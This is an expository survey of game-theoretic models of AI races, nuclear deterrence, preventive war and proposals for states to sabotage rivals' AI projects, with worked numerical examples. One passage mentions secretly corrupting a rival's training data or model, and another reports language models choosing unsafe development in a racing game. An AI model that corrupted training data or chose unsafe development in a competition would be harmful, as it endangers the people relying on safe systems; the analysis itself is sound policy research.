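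Suppose that winning is worth half as much as a catastrophe costs, and that a developer's chance of winning is proportional to how far it has loosened its restrictions. Loosening them to a level of 1 is safe, and each further unit adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, that risk is 4.5 per cent with two developers, 2.1 per cent with five and zero with ten. When there are many rivals, loosening restrictions slightly further than the others improves a developer's chance of winning by less, but adds just as much danger. A single developer would take no risk.

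By Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of developers only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. If the benefit is larger, a third developer makes matters worse. For most people, the harm from an existential catastrophe would far exceed the benefit of any victory, although some of those in charge of a race may disagree.

Polborn also finds that all the developers end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. If one of the five values winning as much as it fears a catastrophe, the risk in the example is 7.4 per cent instead of 2.1. Adding competitors can therefore increase the risk in practice even when the formula shows it falling, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that values winning highly. There is also always an equilibrium in which no developer has any restrictions, because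 one that adopted them alone would lose ground without making anyone safer.

Polborn's result differs from the earlier one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who included Polborn, because the models make different assumptions about how a developer's carelessness affects the risk. In the illustration with divided resources, a firm that cuts its precautions increases the danger only if it wins, so its cuts add less to the overall danger as rivals enter. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others raises the risk whoever wins. Armstrong and colleagues' rule resembles the illustration, because only the winner can cause a disaster. To judge whether a merger of AI companies would reduce the danger, an analyst must therefore first decide whether the losing developers' systems could also cause a catastrophe.

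### Leads, laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public knowledge, a longer lead always makes the winner more careful, because the laggard never gets to use its technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a laggard act before it has caught up. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that masters the technology can use it without danger. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, where e measures enmity, and −1 if there is a disaster.

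Suppose a laggard has one chance to act before the leader wins. The attempt succeeds with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The laggard should gamble if its enmity, e, is greater than d/(w + d). When success and disaster each have a probability of 20 per cent, enmity must exceed 0.5. If the chance of success rises to 60 per cent and the chance of disaster stays the same, enmity only has to exceed 0.25. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it badly wants to win and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance.

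If such a laggard catches up, it may no longer need to gamble because it can compete with a safer version, which lowers the total risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, however, the laggard waits while it is behind, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to overtake the United States in developing a weapon, but that Russia might. A leader that expects an opponent to cut corners may also act early to prevent it.

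#### How safety improvements can increase the total risk

Making the most powerful version safer can increase the probability that the race ends in disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. The total risks in this table follow from the example's other inputs.

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk |
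|---|---|---|
| 15% | both use it | 16% |
| 18% | the leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits | 9% |
| 25% | both wait | 4% |

If the most powerful version carries an 18 per cent danger, both states use it when the laggard catches up, and the total risk rises to 19 per cent. At 25 per cent, they use a weaker version even when they are level. Their behaviour changes at about 17 and 20 per cent. Cutting the danger from 25 to 15 per cent would therefore quadruple the total risk, because both states would start to use the most powerful version. Even at 5 per cent, the lowest value this example allows, the total risk would be about 5 per cent, slightly higher than at 25 per cent, when both states are afraid to use that version.

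This kind of risk compensation depends on the states having held back before the improvement. If they were already using the most powerful version of the technology, making it safer reduces the total risk. Bitter enemies are more likely to be in that position, so safety research is more likely to help in a race between them than in one between milder rivals. Stafford and colleagues look at the safest equilibrium in each case and leave out the benefits of using the technology, for which a state might reasonably accept a slightly higher total risk.

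### Experiments on racing

#### People

The models assume that racers work out the best balance between speed and safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, tested how people choose between them. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A player who chose Safe earned 1 if the other also chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

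The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and if the two were tied they shared it. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who finished behind kept their earnings from each round and faced no setback.

The expected payoffs for a player who makes the same choice throughout a nine-round race are as follows.

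| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

If the players had to make one choice for the whole race, the game would be a Deadlock at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and a Stag Hunt at 60 or 90 per cent. But they could choose again each round, and one Unsafe round is enough to beat a player who always chooses Safe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, choosing Unsafe once carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to always choose Safe, even at the highest risk.

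The experimenters had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The experimenters then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Participants who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

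The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants chose it again slightly more often when their lead was larger. The experimenters had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm the results.

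The experiment shows that people respond to a rival's speed. It doesn't test whether a shared danger would make them more careful, because the setback destroyed only the winner's earnings.

#### Language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026) gave seven language models the same two-player race, with the same prize and the same three levels of risk. They also ran races with three to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they used 41 questions to check whether the models understood the game. Models could often repeat the rules correctly but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for the two choices, could alter their later choices.

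Some language models chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded very differently to an opponent's last move, to the level of risk or to being behind. Pham and colleagues conclude that similar averages do not show that a model reasons as people do. A language model's play is poor evidence of how companies or governments would behave, particularly if changing the labels can reverse its choices. It is more relevant to how AI systems might act in a competition, but the results apply only to the models and instructions tested.

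The frequency of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Comparing group sizes can't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the income from each round also changes with the size of the group. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 a round in a group of two but loses 0.2 a round in a group of five. If everyone in the group of five chooses Unsafe, each player earns 0.8. A model that chose Unsafe more often against four opponents might be responding to the cost of safety rather than the number of competitors.

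## Deterrence and the deliberate use of risk

Developers who cut corners accept some danger because caution would slow them down, but a government in a nuclear crisis may raise the danger on purpose because it frightens the other side too. Raising the danger on purpose is a form of deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that the other side believes will follow.

### What deterrence requires

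Deterrence works only against an actor that has something to lose and believes the threat. The threatening side must be able to tell who committed the act (attribution). The actor must also control its own conduct, because a threat cannot prevent an accident or a launch by a disobedient officer.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 60 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, and would then retaliate half the time, the attacker's expected loss is 15 and it holds back. If the chance of identification falls to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 7.5 and the attack is worthwhile. Doubling the severity of the threatened retaliation doesn't help if it also makes the victim half as likely to retaliate, because the expected loss stays the same.

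A threat also has to be conditional. A state that expects the same punishment whether or not it complies has no reason to comply.

Threatening retaliation is only one way to discourage an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller also lists denial, which means making the attack likely to fail, and positive inducements, which make peace more attractive. Denial depends less on identifying the attacker than retaliation does, because an attacker that expects to fail has little reason to try, even if it would never be identified.

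### Weapons that survive a first strike

In the 1950s American strategists foresaw a time when the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a massive nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Second-strike forces are weapons that can survive such an attack and be used to retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) argues that such forces make defence impossible and that each side therefore has to rely on deterrence.

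Weapons that cannot survive an attack make war more likely, because they give both sides a reason to strike first. In the earlier nuclear example, peace was worth 0, striking first −2, striking when the other side also strikes −4, and holding back under attack −5. With these payoffs, a state should strike if it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to do so. If the rival's weapons were so exposed that a first strike would destroy nearly all of them, striking first might be worth −0.5, and the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. If both sides' weapons could survive, a first strike would not weaken the reply. War would then be worth −5 to each side whoever began it, and neither would gain by beginning it, however likely it thought an attack was.

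"The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes how two states can end up at war although neither wanted anything from the other. A state whose weapons are exposed may strike because it fears an attack, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to strike first. The remedy is to protect the weapons, but protecting cities may do harm, because a state that feels safe from retaliation is freer to attack. The superpowers accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

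### The threat that leaves something to chance

If second-strike forces make retaliation certain, carrying out a nuclear threat is suicidal, and an opponent may not believe the threat. Schelling proposed that a state can instead threaten to create a risk of war, rather than to start one. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two quarrelling climbers roped together beside a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But one can move closer to the edge, where she might slip and pull both of them down, and the other may give in to make her come back.

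Suppose a challenger would gain 1 by seizing a disputed territory and lose 50 in a nuclear war. If the challenge leads to war with probability r, its expected value is (1 − r) × 1 − r × 50, or 1 − 51r. Any risk of war above 1 in 51, about 2 per cent, deters the challenger. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of nuclear attack it will run to prevail.

The defender also has a limit on the risk it will accept. If it would lose 2 by giving way and 50 in a war, it will run a risk of up to 4 per cent to keep the territory, so it can credibly raise the risk above what the challenger will tolerate. If it would lose only 0.5 by giving way, its limit is 1 per cent, and the challenger can outlast it. If each side would lose 5,000 in a war instead of 50, all these limits would fall about a hundredfold, but the same side would give way in each case. A worse catastrophe therefore lets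 states deter each other with smaller risks.

An analyst cannot fix the probability of war before analysing such a crisis, because it depends on how much risk the two sides choose to run. If the territory became worth 5 to the challenger, the highest risk of war it would accept would rise from 2 to 9 per cent, and a defender with a limit of 4 per cent could no longer deter it. A figure taken from earlier crises would be little use because the states in those crises had different things at stake.

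According to Powell, a crisis occurs only when the states are unsure which of them has more resolve. If both know, the less resolute one gives way at the start, since it would have to give way later anyway. For example, a challenger might think there is an even chance that the defender will yield at once, and plan to back down if the defender resists, after a confrontation with a 1 per cent risk of war. The possibility that the defender yields contributes an expected gain of 0.5, and the possibility that it resists contributes an expected loss of 0.25. The challenger therefore starts a crisis that it would have avoided if it had known the defender would resist.

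Leaders can use risk this way without being reckless. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 believed nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start one, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviet Union. They disliked backing down even more than raising the risk.

Missile defences can make a state willing to run more risk. If a defence has an even chance of stopping an attack completely, the expected loss from a nuclear attack in the example falls from 50 to 25, and the highest risk of attack the challenger will accept rises from 1 in 51 to 1 in 26. At that limit, an attack is nearly twice as likely, but the chance that one gets through is 1 in 52, almost the same as before. Powell concludes that unless an American missile defence was extremely effective, it would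 probably raise both chances, because the United States would press its interests harder in a crisis.

The balance of military power plays almost no part in this account. In a later model by Powell, a challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force also brings more risk of escalation. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve.

### Accidental war

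A nuclear war could also start without a crisis, for example because a warning system mistakes something harmless for missiles. If a war of this kind has a constant 1 per cent chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. This calculation doesn't involve anyone trying to influence anyone else, so it resembles the calculation for asteroids.

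Engineers can estimate how often sensors, computers and the locks on warheads fail, how often operators make routine mistakes, and how likely several failures are to coincide. But they cannot use the same methods to predict whether leaders will put their forces on alert or whether an officer will believe a false alarm, because both depend on what each side expects the other to do.

Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In quiet times, when the daily chance of an attack is perhaps 1 in 100,000, an alarm means there is about a 1 per cent chance that missiles are coming. In a crisis, when officers put the daily chance at 1 in 100, the same alarm means there is a 91 per cent chance. A false alarm is therefore far more dangerous in a crisis, even though the equipment is just as reliable.

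The constant 1 per cent may therefore be an average of very different years. If the risk is 0.1 per cent in a quiet year and 9.1 per cent in a crisis year, and one year in ten is a crisis year, the average is still 1 per cent. The chance of war over 50 years is 41 per cent with five crisis years and 5 per cent with none. Diplomats could then reduce the risk of accidental war far more by preventing crises than engineers could by making quiet years safer.

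Safer equipment may also lengthen a crisis. Suppose each day of a confrontation carries a 0.1 per cent risk of accidental war, and the less resolute side gives way when the total reaches 2 per cent, after about 20 days. If engineers halve the daily risk, and both sides know it, the confrontation may last 40 days and carry the same total risk. The improvement still lowers the total risk if the crisis ends before 40 days for other reasons.

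*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) combines chosen and accidental risk in one model. A defender chooses how strongly to arm, which sets its chance p of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to make a demand, and the defender decides whether to fight. A war can become nuclear by accident at a constant rate n, and it ends conventionally at a rate of α / [p(1 − p)], where α is a constant. The rate of conventional endings is lowest when the sides are evenly matched, so wars between equals last longest and give accidents the most time to happen.

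Suppose n is 2 per cent a month and α is 0.1. An evenly matched war then lasts 2.4 months on average and has a 4.8 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts less than a month on average and the chance of it becoming nuclear is 1.8 per cent. States that do fight therefore have a reason to use overwhelming force. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly, when earlier theories would have predicted restraint.

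Nuclear risk can also lower or raise the number of conventional troops a defender needs. It makes war worse for the challenger, so fewer troops may be enough to deter an attack. But it also makes the defender less willing to fight, and if that is the main weakness in the defender's threat, the defender needs more troops to be willing to fight.

Brinkmanship works only if there is a real possibility of accidents. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, the belief that war can start inadvertently is the basis of Schelling's strategy. Perfectly reliable controls would therefore remove the threat that brinkmanship relies on, along with the risk of accidental war.

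#### A criticism of strategic rationality

In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) objects to the concept of rationality used in game-theoretic models of deterrence. Game theory counts an actor as rational if it ranks outcomes consistently and chooses accordingly. The actor doesn't have to understand why the outcomes matter, so by this definition a computer can be as rational as a president. Amadae argues that this "mindless" rationality lets governments treat preparing to destroy humanity as a sound decision.

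Amadae also argues that game theory leads to a more aggressive posture than mutual assured destruction, in which each side keeps its weapons in reserve to answer a nuclear attack. A threat of pointless revenge is hard to believe, so a state that wants to be believed must prepare to fight and win a nuclear war. Strategists call this posture NUTS (Nuclear Utilization Targeting Selection), and Amadae says it had prevailed in US policy by 1980.

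Game theory doesn't have to lead there. Schelling's threats work without anybody intending to fight, and Amadae acknowledges that Schelling used the Prisoner's Dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction. The policy that follows from a model depends on what the modeller assumes states want, and mathematics can't supply that assumption. The criticism is stronger where governments hand decisions to machines. An automatic response would make the threat of retaliation believable, because nobody could call it off. But at the false-alarm rate given above, a system that launched on every alarm would have a 31 per cent chance of starting a war within a year.

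### Pandemic weapons and terrorists

Threats of retaliation can deter a state from releasing a contagious pathogen, but they are weaker than against a missile attack because the victims may not know for months whether an outbreak is natural, a laboratory leak or an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call biological weapons "highly uncontrollable" because they can copy themselves. This gives states another reason to hold back. If an attack is worth 10 to a state but the disease would probably spread back and do it harm worth 12, the attack isn't worthwhile even if nobody ever identifies its source. A state that had secretly vaccinated its own people would lose this reason for restraint, though the vaccinations might also expose it.

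Threats can do little about leaks from a weapons laboratory except discourage a government from running one.

The prospect of a catastrophe would frighten a state, but it attracts terrorists who want one. They may still care about failing, so defences that make failure likely could deter them (deterrence by denial), although attackers adapt to defences. Governments can also threaten those who help terrorists, such as a state that shelters them or a company that sells them equipment, since these helpers usually have something to lose.

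Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose influencing the intentions of great powers but limiting the capabilities of terrorists and small rogue states. They propose that governments track advanced AI chips, as they track enriched uranium, and protect AI models that could help people design pathogens. They note that the United States helped secure Russian nuclear and chemical material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted terrorists or rogue states to get it.

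In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon expects AGI to threaten national security mainly by putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. If he is right, a growing share of the danger will come from people governments cannot identify in time or deter with threats.

### War to prevent a shift in power

Deterrence can fail even between states that understand each other perfectly. In 1995 Fearon explained how an expected shift in power can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. The declining state may fight before the shift happens because it fears what its rival will demand once the rival is stronger, and the rival cannot credibly promise to limit those demands.

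Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would settle the dispute for good, and each side would lose 100 by fighting it. One state has an even chance of winning if it fights now, so war is worth 500 − 100, or 400, to it. In a year, its rival's new technology will reduce that chance to 10 per cent. War would then be worth 90 − 100, or −10, so the declining state would rather get nothing than fight. The most the rival can give it before the shift is the full 100 for the first year. The declining state therefore attacks now, although an equal split for ten years would have been worth 500 to each side. The rival would gladly promise that split, but it would have no reason to keep its promise once it was stronger.

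If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall to only 45 per cent, waiting could be worth up to 405, and the two states could avoid war. Large, sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because one year of concessions can't make up for nine years of losses.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI for this reason. They think it especially likely if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. The temptation has nuclear precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The temptation does not always lead to war, since the United States did not attack and China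 tested a bomb in 1964.

AGI may also shift power less than governments fear. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a state without a second-strike force. Fearon replies that the attacker could never test a strike on these weapons under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them. A state with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. But Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival will soon be able to destroy a second-strike force could cause an attack even if doing so is impossible.

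### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI) propose deterring any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. They argue that rivals have reason to fear such a project because the state can dominate them if it keeps control of its AI and endangers everyone if it loses control. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is complete, and a state that expects this will not begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers.

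A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project could start with espionage and then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles or threaten the rival's other assets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rival could not protect its project by building underground. That would take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

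Sabotage deters a state mainly by denial, since it takes away what the state hoped to gain. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to the state and the project costs 1. If a sabotaged project yields nothing, rivals need a better than 90 per cent chance of stopping it to deter the state. If sabotage also causes a further loss of 5, for instance by damaging the rest of the economy, the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

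Rivals must also be willing to carry out a threat of sabotage. With the illustrative payoffs from the earlier race model, leaving another state's project alone is worth −5.7 if the project carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster and −21.2 if it carries a 20 per cent chance. If sabotage would certainly stop the project but might start a war worth −90, the same as losing control of the AI, it is worthwhile when the chance of war is below 6 per cent in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. A greater shared danger therefore makes the threat of sabotage more believable. Tan's claim that shared ruin does not deter, which an article from the Lowy Institute also makes about Washington and Beijing, concerns states that cannot sabotage and can only race or watch.

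A stable balance of this kind requires each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's work, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The paper cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of German nuclear research in the Second World War. These cases show that states sabotage projects they fear, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters states from pursuing such projects, because all three targets had gone ahead with theirs.

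#### Two accounts of the incentives

Root's models for RAND give less reason for optimism about what sabotage achieves. In his first model, which has a single round, the United States and China sabotage each other in equilibrium. He then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI might make possible), repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

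Root's first result raises a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that rivals will leave a state alone if it has no threatening project. But if sabotaging a rival benefits a state whatever the rival does, a state that holds back will be sabotaged anyway, so the threat is unconditional and gives no reason for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues do want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers, and to use inspections to distinguish these from dangerous projects.

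Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the Prisoner's Dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps.

| Argument | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| A race makes several catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
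| The winner may not gain decisive power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | on the border |
| Cooperation reduces the risks further | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

Adding the catastrophes makes a mutual race worse without changing the game. If the rival holds back, doubt about how much power the winner would have makes restraint as good as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. Only the last step, which assumes that cooperation will bring the benefits they expect, gives a state a positive reason to hold back. They also warn that only the order of the payoffs matters.

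They could have reached a similar result sooner. When they add the catastrophes, they lower the payoff from a mutual race but not from racing alone, although a lone racer could also lose control of its AI. If they had lowered both payoffs by 1, the game would have reached the border at that point, even with no uncertainty about how much power the winner would gain.

They doubt this power partly because a state that falls behind can steal the leader's model or attack its data centres, so a small lead may not last. They add that when a state races, it encourages its rivals to race. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no state can be certain of that.

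#### Detection, escalation and red lines

A state can sabotage only the projects it can find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms, better chips and ways of spreading training over many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Deterrence might then slow AI development but could not stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want states to use that time to develop inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

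Mistakes are likely even while the data centres are large. Suppose one site in 20 houses a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies recognise nine in ten of those sites but also wrongly suspect one in 20 of the rest. About half of the suspected sites would then have no forbidden project.

Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But a government that blames bad luck learns nothing about its rivals' determination and will probably try again. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it deters only governments that know it is possible. Covert sabotage is also hard to deter because, as Mueller notes, a victim that cannot identify the saboteur cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

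The danger of escalation may grow as AI projects become more secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to become much better protected against hackers and spies, possibly with the help of AI. If states could stop these projects only with missiles, a mistaken attack might lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states develop more kinds of cyberattack and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the danger of escalation as an objection and reply that an AI race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, but they can't say which risk is greater.

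Deterrence also needs a line that both sides recognise. Everyone can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon, but AI improves gradually, and no agreed test shows when a project has become a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance how they would respond at each stage. That would help, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that all the important leaders must already believe that their rivals would act. Otherwise, a leader could cross the line expecting no response.

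Waiting for clear evidence may not be safe either. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do AI research. A rival would then have to act early, when it knows least about what it is attacking. Kreps considers this period of uncertainty the main danger and suggests that faster, more open development could shorten it. In the same collection, Brundage objects that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety.

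Other strategists would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States develop defences against weapons that use AI and make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that the country could survive a rival's breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead leave the largest projects vulnerable, as the superpowers left their cities vulnerable.

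The nuclear comparison does not settle this disagreement, because a data centre resembles both a city and a weapon. Exposed weapons give each side a reason to strike first, and exposed AI projects could do the same if each state hoped to cripple the other's project and finish its own. The victim could still retaliate against the attacker's project if its hackers and missiles did not depend on the data centres it had lost.

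## Choosing a method of analysis for a given risk

Whether a government should sabotage a rival's AI project, prepare to live with it or ignore it depends partly on how the rival would respond. Modeling those responses takes time and requires figures that nobody has measured, so an analyst should first check whether a model could change the decision.

### Solving the decision twice

An analyst can check whether strategic interaction matters by solving the decision twice, first with a fixed forecast of the other actor's behaviour and then with the other actor responding to what the analyst's own side does. If both solutions recommend the same choice throughout the plausible range of inputs, the analyst can leave the interaction out.

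In the race with a single shared disaster, winning is worth 10, losing −4 and ruin −90. Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of holding back, and that this might rise to 60 per cent if the rival could see the state hold back first. The state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Probability of disaster | Race | Restrain, rival's chance fixed at 30% | Restrain, rival's chance rises to 60% |
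|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2 | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| 20% | −13.9 | −14.8 | −8.5 |
| 50% | −42.5 | −32.9 | −18.8 |

At a 20 per cent risk, racing is slightly better than restraint under the fixed forecast. Once the rival can respond, restraint is clearly better, and a state that ignored the response would be 5.4 worse off. A smaller response would also be enough, since restraint is better whenever it raises the rival's chance of holding back above 34 per cent. If the rival could also see the state racing, it would race too, and racing would be worth only −15.6.

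At a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the game is a Deadlock and racing is better however the rival responds. At 50 per cent, restraint is better under either forecast. The two solutions differ only when the risk is between 11 and 23 per cent. An analyst who is confident that the risk is outside that range can therefore skip the game-theoretic analysis, unless the rival's response might be very different from the one assumed.

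This check does not show whether the original forecast was sound. With a fixed forecast, the threshold for restraint at a 20 per cent risk is still 36 per cent. If the evidence is consistent with any figure from 20 to 50 per cent, the analyst needs a better forecast, and may have to model the rival's decision to get one.

### Models with one decision-maker

Some economists have asked how much existential risk humanity should accept for the benefits of AI, as if a single planner decided for everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use. The planner should keep using AI as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

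In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the planner uses AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the limit falls to five times consumption. The current value is already above that, so the planner should never start.

How long the planner keeps using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the planner uses AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, against 1 for logarithmic utility), the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a 4 per cent chance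 of extinction. Both results assume an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, and Jones says that the annual risks are "completely made up".

In a second version, the planner takes a single gamble when AI arrives. With a coefficient of 2, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for growth of 10 per cent a year. Infinite consumption would raise that limit to only 7.1 per cent, because well-being has an upper limit at this coefficient. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the planner would accept a risk of 29 per cent for the same growth.

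These results could replace some of the invented payoffs in a race model. A limit of 4.9 per cent implies that extinction is about 19 times as bad as successful AI is good, and a limit of 29 per cent implies a ratio of about 2.4. The illustrative race uses a ratio of 9.

But Jones's planner chooses between having AI and not having it. A state in a race may instead have to choose between its own AI and an equally dangerous one built by a rival, as the states in Tan's model do, and it would then have no reason to stop at 4.9 per cent. Jones also sets aside how anyone could shut AI down, and he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. His planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population.

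#### Faster growth and the time spent in danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely over the whole future. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own annual risk, and faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 1 per cent a year for 50 years, after which new technology makes it safe. Its chance of surviving is 61 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. If progress stops halfway, the risk continues at 1 per cent a year, and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

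Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model includes a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, giving up a little consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The annual risk can therefore rise and later fall, even if each new technology would, without precautions, be more dangerous than the last. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

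Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, faster progress only makes the same experiments happen sooner. Speeding up dangerous technologies without also speeding up protective ones can even reduce the chance of survival to zero. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growth faster than that would still add to the risk.

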